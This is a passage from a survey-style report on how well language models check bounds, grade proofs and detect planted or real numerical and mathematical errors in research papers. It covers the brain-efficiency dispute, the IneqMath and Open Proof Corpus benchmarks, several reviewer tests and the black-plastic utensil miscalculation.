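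The cable calculation also has two minor slips. A loss of 10.9 decibels leaves 81 milliwatts, not the 94 that the writer used, and the writer gave the capacity in gigahertz instead of gigabits per second. Neither changes the result noticeably. An auditor that reported only these slips would be correct about both, but its report wouldn't help the reader judge whether Cannell's limit holds.

Cannell later regretted calling the wiring limit "fundamental" and accepted that he should have written "limits for conventional computation". He had meant a trade-off between size and energy for very small devices that lose their signal energy as heat, and he agreed that larger signals, such as electromagnetic waves, can do better. He still thought it telling that chips and nerve fibres had converged on similar energies per bit per unit distance. The contest's organiser, a self-described layman, gave prizes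 for new technical arguments and did not rule on who was right, but he moved from being very sympathetic to Cannell's view to being "much more skeptical". The critics have the better case on the literal question of thermodynamic limits, but it is less clear whether the brain is close to the best that conventional hardware could do.

Other commenters on the award post objected to the units. One argued that floating-point operations per second, the usual measure of a computer's speed, and "synaptic ops" are "fundamentally incomparable". On that view, the ratio would be meaningless even with a value chosen for N, because a synaptic event isn't a fixed amount of computation.

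Another objection was that Cannell misapplied the limit, because a bound on efficiency does not bound total ability. A commenter on his post argued that even if the brain were as efficient as possible, an AI could run on a machine the size of a factory. Birds may use less energy per mile than jets, but jets are faster and carry passengers. Cannell replied that he was only arguing against a scenario in which an AI on ordinary hardware rapidly makes itself vastly more efficient.

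### The same bound as a ceiling on the brain

Landauer's bound can also give an upper limit on how much the brain computes. Dividing the brain's 20 watts by 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erasure gives at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. This figure is useful as an upper bound. According to the notes on Kaplan, such bounds help counter the view that "we really just don't know" how much the brain computes.

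The upper bound from Landauer's principle would be far too high as an estimate of the brain's computation. The physicist David Wolpert expected this use of the principle to give "substantial overestimates", because a neuron uses complicated machinery to send a single bit (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert*, 2020). The physicist Jess Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain's computation is anywhere near the limit, and gave the example of cells that use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits (Open Philanthropy, *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel*, 2020).

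Writers often leave out a further condition of the bound. As Potapov points out in *The Finite-Time Exergy Limit of Computation* (2026), it assumes infinitely slow, reversible operation. The bound still holds for a fast computer, which cannot erase a bit using less than kT ln 2 of energy. But a fast computer has to use more than that, so the mistake would be to treat the bound as achievable. An auditor therefore has to check whether a missing condition makes a bound false or only unreachable.

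No one seems to have published a test of a language model on the brain dispute. The dispute shows what auditing a bound can involve, but not how well models do it. It would make a poor test now, because both sides' arguments have been public since 2023 and a model may have seen them in training.

### Model judges for inequality proofs

The closest mathematical task is proving inequalities, since an inequality is a bound. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) introduces IneqMath, a benchmark with 200 test problems written by medal-level competitors in the International Mathematical Olympiad. In some problems, the model has to determine the relation between two expressions, such as ≤ or ≥. In others, it has to find the best possible constant, for example the largest C for which a + b ≥ C√(ab) holds for all positive a and b.

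The second kind makes it easy to misuse a bound. Trying a = 1 and b = 4 gives 5 ≥ 2C, so C can be at most 2.5. A solver who answers 2.5 has mistaken an upper bound for the value, which is 2, as a = b shows. Sheng and colleagues call this kind of mistake generalising from a toy case. To detect it, they used a "judge", a language model instructed to look for one type of flaw, and they used three more judges for other flaws. They then compared the judges' verdicts with human labels on 80 solutions.

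| Judge | What it looks for | Agreement with human labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Toy case | A general claim that rests on particular examples | 91% |
| Logical gap | A step or a bound without justification | 96% |
| Numerical approximation | Rounding that affects the derivation or the answer | 96% |
| Numerical computation | Wrong arithmetic | 71% |

The arithmetic judge did worst, even though it converted the expressions to Python code and ran them. A single judge instructed to look for all the flaws at once agreed poorly with the human labels. This suggests that asking a model one narrow question at a time works better than asking whether an argument is sound, though 80 solutions is a small sample.

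Sheng and colleagues used these judges to score solutions by 29 models, which were far better at finding bounds than at justifying them. Grok 3 mini gave the right final answer to 71.5% of the problems, but only 6% of its solutions also passed every check. For o1, an OpenAI model, the figures were 62.5% and 8%. On average across the models, 85% of solutions had a logical gap and 60% relied on toy cases, while only 7% had an arithmetic error.

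Some of the low scores reflect the test conditions. The reasoning models were limited to 10,000 tokens. With that limit, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the right final answer only 7% of the time, probably because it often ran out of tokens. In a separate experiment on 40 of the problems, 43% of its solutions passed every check, rising to 48% after it criticised and revised its own work. All these models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to current models.

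None of the four judges checks specifically whether a theorem's conditions hold, and a worked example in IneqMath's training data shows why that check is hard to get right. The problem covers all real numbers a, b and c. The solution applies Minkowski's inequality to quantities such as 1 − b, which is negative when b is greater than 1, although the accompanying note states the inequality only for positive numbers. The step is still valid, because it needs only the fact that one side of a triangle is never longer than the other two together, which also holds for negative coordinates. A judge that compared the step only with the note would wrongly mark it as an error.

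Sheng and colleagues found that some weaker models did worse when given one or two commonly used theorems as hints. They suggest that these models misapplied the theorems or were distracted by irrelevant ones.

### Grading proofs about as well as people

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) covers the grading of whole proofs on a larger scale. It contains 5,062 proofs by six models for competition problems. Thirteen people with experience of the IMO or its national selection rounds marked the proofs as correct or incorrect, and models then graded 292 of them.

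| Grader | Agreement with the human label |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5, majority of five attempts | 90.8% |
| GPT-5, one attempt | 89.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one attempt | 85.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, one attempt | 70.6% |
| Calling every proof incorrect | 64% |
| GPT-4.1, one attempt | 61.4% |

The score in the row for calling every proof incorrect follows from the share of test proofs that were correct, which was only 36%. GPT-4.1 scored lower than this baseline.

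Two people who graded the same proof agreed 90.4% of the time, which is why Dekoninck and colleagues describe the best models as human-level judges. This figure understates each person's accuracy, because a disagreement can come from a mistake by either. If each person errs independently with probability p, they agree with probability (1 − p)² + p², and setting this to 0.904 gives p of about 5%. On the same assumption, GPT-5's single-attempt score implies an error rate of about 6%. However, most human disagreements came from errors that one grader overlooked. If there are subtle errors that people and models both tend to miss, both estimates are too low.

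Giving the models a correct solution to compare with made little difference. GPT-5 scored 89.3% without one and 89.0% with one, and no model's change was statistically significant. In Zhang's benchmark, by contrast, the correct figure reveals unit and scale errors. A flawed proof can take a different route from the reference, so the grader still has to follow its reasoning.

Models also had more trouble grading their own proofs. OpenAI's o3 graded 77% of its own proofs correctly and 85% to 88% of those by three other models. The same pattern held for two of those three models, but not for Qwen3. If a model's estimate includes a bound, it may therefore be better to have a different model check it.

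### Checking a theorem's conditions one by one

A whole-proof grade doesn't show how well a model detects misapplied theorems. Several papers from 2026 address that mistake directly. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a benchmark for writing and checking proofs, has a category called theorem misapplication, in which a model invokes a theorem "without verifying its prerequisites or while violating them". These faults are quite different, because violating a condition may lead to a false conclusion, while a writer who doesn't verify one may only be leaving out something obvious.

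Two prompts for model graders treat the distinction differently. One of the prompts in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) tells the grader to list the conditions of every theorem and mark the proof incorrect if any condition "is not verified for a specific application". The prompt in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) also requires a list, but the grader must check for itself that each condition holds and, before flagging a gap, try to repair it without adding an assumption or weakening the conclusion. In the Minkowski example, a grader following the first prompt would have to mark the proof incorrect, while one following the second could substitute the more general version of the inequality and accept the step.

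The second approach suits rough arguments better, because they hardly ever include a check that a bound's conditions hold. It also gives the model more discretion. A model that is good at repairing arguments might supply a justification the author never had, or construct reasons to accept a bound that doesn't apply.

There is little direct evidence on whether models notice misapplied bounds. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) reports at least one "smuggled premise", an unsupported assumption on which the proof depends, in each of eight model-written proofs on research-level questions. One proof relied on a real theorem about an untwisted setting, although "the twist is the entire point of the question". An automated detector missed four of the eight, all of which had implicit premises. These proofs either used a named theorem in the wrong setting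 or included a formal manipulation without comment. The author expects that a second pass, checking the conditions of each named theorem, would have caught three of the four, but made this prediction after seeing the errors. The sample also contained no sound proofs, so it can't show how many false alarms the pass would raise.

Training can somewhat improve models' ability to notice when a result doesn't apply. In *Reliable Use of Lemmas via Eligibility Reasoning and Section-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) note that models often use lemmas (intermediate theorems) "without validating assumptions". They had models assess a lemma in two written sections, and during training they penalised whichever section was responsible for an error. The gains were larger on problems altered so that the lemma no longer applied. On complete mathematics problems, the trained models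 did only modestly better or no better.

A model may also defend a false claim because somebody has presented it as true. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on using language models in economic theory, cites the 2025 benchmark BrokenMath, which gives models false theorems to prove. The strongest model produced "proofs" of about 29% of them. This matters for auditing because people who make flawed arguments usually present the bound with confidence, and a model asked to "check the derivation" may help justify it.

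### Checking answers against physical limits

Engineering problems are closer to rough estimates than competition proofs are, since they concern physical quantities and depend on simplifying assumptions. *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* (Wasiq, Tawseeq and colleagues, 2026) presents 696 such problems with diagrams and a grading system, EngJudge. In EngJudge, a language model separately scores eight stages of a solution, including the assumptions, the choice of equation and the physical interpretation. EngJudge also checks the whole solution for impossible results, such as a negative absolute temperature or a violation of a conservation law.

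A check against Carnot's limit would work in the same way. If a solution gives a heat engine running between 600 K and 300 K an efficiency of 60%, the grader only has to calculate the 50% limit and compare. This finds answers that break a limit, but not arguments that misuse one. A grader who applied the check to the fuel cell at 353 K would reject a correct efficiency of 50%. To avoid this, the grader first has to recognise that Carnot's limit doesn't apply, because a fuel cell isn't a heat engine.

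EngJudge's stages for assumptions and equations are closer to that task. Wasiq and colleagues designed them after studying errors by an older Gemini model in three subjects. In heat and mass transfer, they counted 31 wrong or unjustified assumptions, often because the model had treated a changing temperature as steady. Their list of errors also includes using a formula "outside validity domain", which is the engineering equivalent of applying a bound whose conditions aren't met. They don't report how often the grader finds such errors.

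When a single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro graded all eight stages of Gemini 2.5 Flash's solutions, the average score was 8.0 out of 10. With EngJudge, which used the same grading model, the average was 2.9. Wasiq and colleagues attribute the gap to the single call's tendency to accept solutions that look plausible. But part of the gap comes from EngJudge's rule of lowering each stage's score when earlier stages are weak. Without that rule, its average rises to 4.1.

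Nine students also assessed EngJudge, on four questions each, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.975 with its scores. But the students could see EngJudge's scores as they worked, which may have influenced them. The study is therefore better evidence that people find the scores reasonable than that EngJudge catches the errors an expert would find without seeing its scores.

### When nobody has written the conditions down

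In most of these tests, the auditor can find the relevant conditions in the problem, in a reference solution or in a textbook statement of the theorem. Abstracts are less complete. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which turned results from recent mathematics papers into test questions, found that many abstracts omit essential conditions, such as n > 1, that appear only in the full paper. It gave a model the full text and told it to discard any question with a condition missing.

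A rough argument often has no fuller text to consult. Someone who writes that "the link carries 10 gigabits per second" may not mention that this is a maximum, and Yudkowsky's phrase "the thermodynamic limit" was vague enough to allow a long dispute about which computers he meant. The auditor has to supply the condition from its own knowledge and then decide whether the author's meaning satisfies it. A model may therefore fail here even if it can perfectly check a list of conditions it is given.

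The standards of a proof are also wrong for an estimate. IneqMath's approximation judge flags a derivation that replaces √2 with 1.414. In an order-of-magnitude argument, replacing √2 with 1 is usually fine, so an auditor applying a mathematician's standards would flag nearly every line.

How much a violated condition matters depends on the margin, as with the ten-day deadline for the data transfer. Suppose someone argues only that the brain uses at least a thousand times Landauer's minimum. With the figures above, the claim holds whether a synaptic event erases one bit or 10,000, so an auditor needn't settle the exact number. It fails if the right comparison is Cannell's analog multiplication, where the multiple is 200. A useful auditor would identify the choice of comparison as the assumption to examine, which is harder than marking a proof correct or incorrect.

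These proof tests include no real equivalent of mistaking a loose bound for an estimate. In a proof, "at most 8 billion fraudulent votes" is true, and a grader would be right to accept it. The mistake comes when a reader or a later step treats 8 billion as roughly the number to expect. To catch it, a model has to follow how the argument uses the figure after deriving it. None of these benchmarks directly measures that ability.

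## How many planted errors do models find in whole papers?

The best system tested in 2026 found about nine in ten of the numerical and mathematical errors planted in research papers. In other tests, the rate was as low as 12%. Some of the gap is due to older models, but much of it seems to depend on whether the altered passage contradicts the rest of the paper. This matters for rough estimates because the text often contains nothing else that a wrong figure would contradict.

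### 357 errors in 30 papers

The most detailed test is *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, by Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues. They took 15 astrophysics preprints and 15 machine-learning preprints, all posted after the models' training data ended, and made four copies of each. They left one copy unchanged and planted four errors in each of the other three: a numerical error, a mathematical error, a misdescription of a cited source, and a "general" error, such as a contradiction between the methods and the results. Across these three copies, each type of error appeared once in subtle, once in clear and once in blatant form. One paper had too few equations for its three mathematical errors, so there were 357 planted errors instead of 360.

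Twelve reviewing systems then read the copies. Six were single calls to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, with either a one-sentence request for a referee report or almost 6,000 words of detailed instructions. Two more used Claude Code, an agent that can run programs, with Opus 4.7 and one of the same two prompts. The ninth was Skepthical, which Zubeldia's team built from many model calls and checking programs. The other three were publicly available reviewers, two of them small models trained on peer-review data.

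A panel of three models judged whether each review described each planted error. For one paper, a team member made the same judgments without seeing the panel's, and agreed with the panel in 127 of 132 cases. The table shows the detection rates for the two error types closest to this report's subject.

| System | Numerical errors, astrophysics | Mathematical errors, astrophysics | Numerical errors, machine learning | Mathematical errors, machine learning |
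| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5, one-line prompt | 80% | 74% | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 80% | 76% | 91% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one-line prompt | 56% | 33% | 56% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed instructions | 79% | 55% | 84% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-line prompt | 13% | 2% | 4% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed instructions | 58% | 45% | 58% | 62% |
| Claude Code, one-line prompt | 42% | 19% | 42% | 24% |
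| Claude Code, detailed instructions | 91% | 71% | 87% | 71% |
| Skepthical | 80% | 74% | 91% | 78% |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 53% | 50% | not run | not run |
| Two small trained reviewers | 7% at best | 2% at best | 4% at best | 2% at best |

Each percentage is based on about 45 errors, so finding one more changes it by about two points, and most have a margin of error of 10 to 15 points. The differences between models are still far too large to be due to chance. When asked for referee reports on astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 reported 80% of the numerical errors and Gemini reported 13%.

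### What the planted errors were

One abstract described a study of the Milky Way and 14 dwarf spheroidal galaxies. The planted version changed 14 to 140, a scale error of one power of ten. The body of the paper still gave the number as 14, and a table listed 14 galaxies, so a reader could find the error without knowing even roughly how many such galaxies exist.

Most of the numerical errors were like this. Zubeldia and colleagues give one example of each of their nine kinds, and seven of the examples conflict with another figure in the same paper. The eighth is an algebra mistake. The ninth changes a table entry from 47,279 galaxies to 47,269, while the abstract gives the total as about 290,000. That total is too rounded to show a change of ten, so no reader could have found the error unless the paper also prints an exact total.

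Another planted error adds a term of the wrong dimension to a formula for the logarithm of the rate at which a galaxy forms stars. The term is 10^M, where M is the logarithm of the galaxy's mass in units of the sun's mass. It represents a mass, while the other terms are pure numbers. Software might miss this, because a mass divided by the sun's mass is strictly a pure number too. The term's size is a better clue, because for a galaxy of ten billion solar masses it adds 10¹⁰ to a logarithm that is normally within a few units of zero.

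In the example closest to a misapplied bound, the original sentence called a limit of about 5 × 10¹⁹ electronvolts "the upper bound on the energy for cosmic-ray protons", and the planted version called it the lower bound. Zubeldia and colleagues classed this as a blatant citation error because it reverses the cited work's conclusion, so there is no separate detection rate for bounds. Citation errors were the hardest type to find in astrophysics. Skepthical, which retrieves and reads the cited papers, found 47% of them, and GPT-5.5 found 18% with the detailed instructions. These rates probably understate the chance of catching the reversed bound, since anyone who knows the subject could reject it without opening the source.

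Some systems found blatant errors much more often than subtle ones. With the one-line prompt, GPT-5.5 found all of the blatant numerical errors (about 15 in each field) but fewer than half of the subtle ones. The blatant errors included order-of-magnitude mismatches like the 140 galaxies. This result fits the near-perfect scores on Zhang's restatement benchmark, where models could also compare the wrong figure with the correct one. The task was harder in the whole papers because the two figures were many pages apart.

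### Telling a model what to look for

Detailed instructions helped the weaker models most. In astrophysics, they raised Claude's detection rate for mathematical errors from 33% to 55% and Gemini's from 2% to 45%. Gemini's initial score therefore understated its ability, since it wrote about other things when asked for a referee report.

The instructions could have helped by naming the kinds of error to look for or by explaining how to look for them. To separate these effects, Zubeldia and colleagues wrote a 471-word prompt that only named the four kinds and gave a short example of each. With this prompt, GPT-5.5 found 89% of the numerical errors and 90% of the mathematical ones in astrophysics, more than with the prompt twelve times as long. In machine learning it found 96% and 91%. These are the best results on the benchmark for the two types taken together, and they came from a single call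 without tools. In astrophysics, though, 17% of GPT-5.5's flags were clearly false with the short prompt, compared with 3% with the long one. The longer prompt may have made the model more selective in what it flagged.

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 machine-learning manuscripts and had two older open-weight models review them. When told only to review, the models found 12% of the errors. Adding one sentence that told them to check the abstract's numbers against the results, and the text against the figures, raised this to 22%. Some of the errors were numerical contradictions, such as a speed-up of 2.25 times in the results and 2.5 times in the abstract. Given only the text and no instruction to check, one model found 36% of these and the other found 1%.

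### What tools added

Claude Code and a single call to Claude Opus 4.7 use the same model, so comparing them shows what tools add. With the detailed instructions, Claude Code found 12 percentage points more of the numerical errors in astrophysics and 16 points more of the mathematical ones. It showed no significant gain in machine learning. Zubeldia and colleagues point out that the machine-learning papers had less to calculate, with a median of 5 displayed equations compared with 12 in astrophysics. The single call also did better in machine learning than in astrophysics, which left less room for improvement.

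The tools helped only when the prompt led the agent to use them. With the one-line prompt, Claude Code wrote no multi-line programs and found fewer errors than the single call. With the detailed instructions, it wrote 21 Python scripts while reviewing the 60 astrophysics copies, so at least 39 of those reviews involved none. Some of the gain may therefore have come from the agent taking more steps and rereading the paper.

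Skepthical makes some of the checks compulsory. Suppose it reads a planted claim that a new method is about 200 times faster, cutting a computation "from about 13 hours to 6 minutes" (the original said 4). Its numerical checker would work as follows:

1. Two models from different companies list the numerical statements in the paper, copying the passage and the number exactly.
2. A program keeps only the statements that appear in both lists.
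3. A third model reads each passage, without being shown the number that the other two reported, and says which number is printed there. The program drops the statement if the answers differ.
4. A fixed piece of code does the arithmetic. Thirteen hours is 780 minutes, and 780 ÷ 6 = 130, so the claimed ratio of 200 fails.
5. Another model reads the whole paper for contradictions between distant passages. Code doesn't verify this step, but the model has to quote the text it objects to.

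To check the mathematics, one model extracts the central equations and writes code to test them, and a second checks that the code matches the paper. A computer-algebra program then tests whether the two sides of an equation are equal, symbolically and at ten random sets of values. A unit library like those described earlier checks the dimensions.

Some errors would pass all of these tests. One planted error changed a formula from relativity, γ² = 1/(1 − v²), where v is speed as a fraction of the speed of light, to γ² = 1/√(1 − v²). Both versions are dimensionless and give 1 for an object at rest, so neither a dimensional check nor that limiting case exposes the change. If the paper states the formula without deriving it, checking the algebra won't expose the change either. Skepthical therefore has a model compare such equations with their standard forms, a check that depends on the model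 knowing those forms.

Skepthical found 36 numerical errors in astrophysics, and its specialised numerical checker identified 27 of them. It also found 31 mathematical errors, but its mathematical checker identified only 7. Models that read the whole paper found most of the rest. The numerical checker missed errors because the system had not selected those statements for checking.

This also helps explain why the elaborate system, Skepthical, didn't beat GPT-5.5 with the 471-word prompt. GPT-5.5 found significantly more numerical and mathematical errors in astrophysics, while Skepthical was better at citations and general errors, so their overall rates were nearly equal, at 71% and 69%. Skepthical took about 24 minutes and cost $2.41 per paper, while a single call with the detailed instructions took about two minutes and cost $0.55.

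A reviewing system can also help by managing the model's context. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, tested OpenAIReview, which reads a paper one passage at a time while keeping a running summary of its definitions, equations and claims. They planted errors in papers from eight fields. On 24 of the papers, GPT-5.5 found 60% of the errors when it read each paper in one go and 72% with OpenAIReview. The gain came from false claims and flawed experiments, which a reader often has to check against a much earlier passage. The detection rate for small changes to equations and numbers rose only from 46% to 47%.

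Combining systems gives a larger and more consistent gain. In astrophysics, Skepthical and Claude Code found numerical errors almost independently. Skepthical missed 20% and Claude Code 9%, so both would miss the same error only about 2% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues reached 83% by pooling six models, compared with 72% for the best single model. In Litvak's test, pooling every system raised the number of errors found from 71 to 93 out of 100. Pooling also combines the systems' false alarms, which neither Nguyen's nor Litvak's test measured directly.

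### How often the flags were false

Zubeldia and colleagues counted false alarms on the clean copies, 15 papers in each field. Of the mathematics flags that the systems based on frontier models raised between them, 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning were judged false, compared with 3% of flags on general issues. These are percentages of flags, not of papers or equations, so they don't show how often a model would wrongly reject a sound derivation.

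For most systems, fewer than 10% of all flags were clearly false. Skepthical raised 106 flags on the astrophysics papers with no planted errors, about seven per paper, and three were clearly false. Many of the others presumably pointed to real faults, since these papers could still contain errors of their own.

This kind of false-alarm rate can also rise when the reader has fewer false flags to deal with. On the clean machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 raised 131 flags with the one-line prompt, of which 12 were clearly false. With the detailed instructions it raised 69, of which 9 were false, so the rate rose from 9% to 13%.

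The figures for mathematics are the least certain, because the team used Skepthical's own mathematical checker to decide whether a flag was false, and that checker had identified only 7 of the 31 errors. It may have been better at testing a specific complaint than at finding errors, but no person checked its verdicts. User votes also suggest that false alarms are a problem. Nguyen and colleagues put OpenAIReview online with an older Claude model, and users voted against 283 of its comments. A model that sorted the votes by likely reason attributed 109 of them to comments that were wrong. Users voted on only 2.5% of all comments, so these votes don't give a false-alarm rate.

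### Errors that fit the rest of the paper

Results are much less favourable on *FLAWS*, a benchmark with 713 planted errors. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5 extract the main claims of papers from a 2025 machine-learning conference, then alter the text so that a claim no longer held but the paper still read as coherent. Five models then searched each paper and each returned up to ten suspicious passages, ranked by importance. GPT 5 did best, including the error among its passages 39% of the time but ranking it first only 9% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro came last, including the error 20% of the time, partly because it typically returned only four passages.

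One of the errors is closer to a flawed rough estimate than anything in the astrophysics papers. It is in a paper about reviewers who cheat by bidding to review their friends' work. A conference scores each pairing of a reviewer and a paper using T, a measure from 0 to 1 of how similar the paper is to the reviewer's own work. In the original, the score is T/2 without a bid and T with one, so a bid doubles it. In the altered version, a bid only adds 0.1.

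Whether this matters depends on the usual size of T, which averages 0.52 in one of the paper's datasets. Under the original rule, an average reviewer who bids scores 0.52 and beats every reviewer who doesn't, since the highest score without a bid is 0.5. Under the altered rule, the same reviewer scores 0.26 + 0.1 = 0.36 and loses to any non-bidder with a similarity above 0.72. Bids then have much less effect, and the paper's claim that cheats can get up to 30% of the papers they want no longer follows from the method. The formula doesn't look wrong by itself, so an auditor has to compare 0.1 with the typical score and work out how it affects the conclusion. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed the error, and Grok 4 listed the passage sixth.

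Detection rates on this benchmark are low partly because Xi and colleagues removed easier errors. They discarded errors that the planting model considered too easy, then had the same model search for the rest and discarded those it found. GPT 5 found 726 of 1,358 (53%) at this stage, after being told that a claim had been broken. The 39% is therefore the detection rate for errors that a strong model had already missed once. GPT 5 later found 31% of the errors that it had planted and previously missed. This suggests that repeated searches can find more, although scoring was also more lenient the second time.

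Dycke and Gurevych (2025) reached an even more negative conclusion in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*. They broke the link between results and conclusions in 133 papers on AI and language processing, for example by reversing the direction of a causal claim or lowering a score in a table from 0.907 to 0.807. For comparison, they made harmless edits to the same papers, such as switching between American and British spelling. In all 12 automatic reviewing systems, the flawed logic did not affect the overall score, the share of positive remarks or the number of remarks about soundness significantly more than the harmless edits did.

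The reviewers may still have mentioned some flaws. The study measured the average change in a review, and the reviews changed a good deal even after harmless edits, which could hide a small effect. To show that their method worked, Dycke and Gurevych also tested it on artificial reviews that named the flaw and gave a lower score, and it detected those easily. But they made these reviews by paraphrasing the original ones, so the artificial reviews varied less than real ones and the effect was easier to see.

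*ProReviewer* (2026) later used 115 of the same flawed papers and checked whether each review listed the flaw as a weakness. The best system, a small model trained for reviewing, listed it in 27% of cases. A much larger open model, prompted in three different ways, listed it in 15% to 21%. Missed numerical inconsistencies were among the main causes of failure. In other cases, the system found the error while working through the paper but left it out of the review.

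### Why the rates differ so much

| Test | What the experimenters planted | What counted as finding it | Best single system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Auditing AI peer reviewers* | 357 errors of four types, with most numerical ones contradicted elsewhere | The review describes the error | 71% in astrophysics, 81% in machine learning |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Altered equations, claims, reasoning and experiments | A comment quotes the altered text and explains the error | 72% |
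| Litvak | 100 errors, some made by deleting text | A comment matches the error | 71% |
| Xi and colleagues | 713 errors that the planting model had missed | One of up to ten passages contains the error | 39% |
| *ProReviewer* | One break in the logic of each of 115 papers | The review lists it as a weakness | 27% |
| Alharbi | 145 contradictions and false claims | The review gives the error's place and nature | 25% |

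The age of the models explains part of the spread. Alharbi's two models and most of Dycke and Gurevych's were several generations behind GPT-5.5. An early experiment shows how quickly models improved. For *ReviewerGPT?*, Liu and Shah (2023) wrote 13 short computer-science papers with one error in each. GPT-4 found 7 of the errors, and the eight other models found none. In a pilot, they also noticed that asking specific questions worked better than asking for a review, which is still true of some current models.

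But GPT-5.5 found 46% of the small changes to equations and numbers in Nguyen and colleagues' test and 80% of the numerical errors in astrophysics, a difference that age can't explain. Nguyen and colleagues ran the models without their reasoning mode, which probably lowered their scores. They also examined 40 of their planted errors and judged seven to be invalid or ambiguous, mostly changes to numbers and to empirical claims. Missing one of those is weak evidence that a model is bad at finding errors.

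For rough estimates, the most important difference between these tests is whether the paper still contains text that contradicts the planted error. If someone changes 14 galaxies to 140 in the abstract and leaves the body alone, the body still gives the correct number. Xi and colleagues, and Dycke and Gurevych, instead asked their models to carry a change through the paper where necessary, which removes some of the contradicting text. None of these tests includes the same error both with and without a contradicting passage, so we can't tell how much of the gap this difference explains.

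Liu and Shah's results support the same conclusion. In all six papers where GPT-4 missed the error, the text didn't include a full proof, so the model had to know from elsewhere that the claim was false. One of their prompts includes an example of this kind, in which a paper claims that any method of searching a sorted list of m numbers needs at least √m comparisons. Binary search, which halves the list at each step, needs only about log₂ m. For a million numbers, that is about 20 comparisons, while the supposed lower bound is 1,000. A reader can tell that the bound is false only by knowing about binary search or thinking of it. In a separate task, choosing the better of two abstracts, GPT-4 interpreted upper bounds correctly but got lower bounds wrong. The task used only one pair of abstracts for each type of bound, and the model is now very old.

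Missing text is even harder for models to detect. Seven of the 100 errors in Litvak's test were missed by every system, and he had created all seven by deleting information rather than inserting a mistake. In one paper, he removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged the omission. An argument that leaves out the conditions under which a bound holds has the same kind of gap.

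## Do models find errors that nobody planted?

Language models have found real errors in published work, including some of the kinds that spoil rough estimates. It is much less clear how often the errors they flag are real. In tests and audits so far, the share that were real has ranged from a few per cent to 100 per cent, depending on the model, the subject and the counting method.

### A lost factor of ten

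In 2024, researchers from the advocacy group Toxic-Free Future and Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam reported finding flame retardants in black plastic utensils, toys and other household products. Their paper estimated how much of one flame retardant, BDE-209, a person might take in from utensils. It compared this with the reference dose, an intake that is unlikely to carry any health risk. Joe Schwarcz went through the calculation in the McGill Office for Science and Society's *Are Black Plastic Spatulas and Serving Spoons Safe to Use?*:

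estimated intake = 34,700 nanograms a day

reference dose = 7,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight a day × 60 kilograms = 420,000 nanograms a day

The paper gave the reference dose as 42,000 instead of 420,000. This scale error made the estimated intake look like 83% of the reference dose, when it was only 8%. Before the error was found, news outlets had told people to throw out their black spatulas.

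Schwarcz pointed out the mistake in a newspaper column. New Zealand's food safety agency also spotted it and contacted the journal (RNZ, 2024). The researchers corrected the figure in December 2024 but said the error did not affect their overall conclusion, according to Retraction Watch's *Viral paper on black plastic kitchen utensils earns second correction*.

People then gave the paper to language models. In *AI #95*, a newsletter from the same month, thezvi reports that OpenAI's o1 found the error on the first attempt, while Claude needed a little extra prompting. thezvi adds that extra prompting doesn't work in practice, presumably because a reader who doesn't know about the error has no reason to keep asking.

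This case is easier than most. The paper gave the dose per kilogram, the body weight and the wrong product, so an auditor only had to multiply 7,000 by 60, without knowing anything about flame retardants or normal doses. A dimensional check would have missed the error. The people who reported o1's success knew in advance that the paper contained a mistake, and they were unlikely to publicise any false alarms o1 raised on other papers.

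### Harder errors in the same paper

The intake of 34,700 nanograms was wrong too. Liu, Brandsma and Schreder (2025), in *Corrigendum to 'From e-waste to living space'*, wrote that they had misinterpreted the formula behind it. The formula came from an earlier study, by Kuang and coworkers, of plastic utensils in hot cooking oil. The corrected calculation is

0.27 × 250,000 × 0.117 ≈ 7,900 nanograms a day.

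Here 250,000 is the median concentration in four utensils, in nanograms per gram, and 0.117 is the share of the chemical that passes into the oil. The units work only if 0.27 is a weight of plastic in grams per day.

The industrial chemist Mark Jones, who asked the journal to retract the paper, gives his own account of the original figure in *A Failed Quest*. In his view, the researchers had averaged all 20 products that they analysed in detail, including toys and hair accessories, and reported the result as the median for kitchen utensils. The average concentration was 1,095 milligrams per kilogram, or 1,095,000 nanograms per gram, and putting that into the formula gives

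0.27 × 1,095,000 × 0.117 ≈ 34,600 nanograms a day.

This is within 1% of the published figure, which is good evidence that Jones is right. He says the researchers still maintain that they reported the median for kitchen items.

Jones's main complaint is that a formula was used outside its conditions, which is one way to misapply a bound. The formula is for plastic in hot oil, and Kuang's team found that ordinary handling transfers none of the chemical. Toys and hairbrushes never touch hot oil, so the formula doesn't apply to them. The correction leaves out two peelers for the same reason. The four remaining samples came from the utensils' grips, and Jones argues that people don't put those in hot oil either, and that the true exposure is therefore zero. Liu and colleagues reply that Kuang's team included grips when measuring the transfer rate, and that nobody knows whether grips touch the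 oil in normal use.

This error is much harder to find than the lost factor of ten, because an auditor has to know or look up the conditions of a formula from another paper, then notice that some of the products don't meet them. The correction reduced the estimate by a factor of 4.4, or 0.64 orders of magnitude, a difference that could easily pass as ordinary uncertainty. The newsletter mentions only one maths error, so it gives no reason to think that o1 noticed this one.

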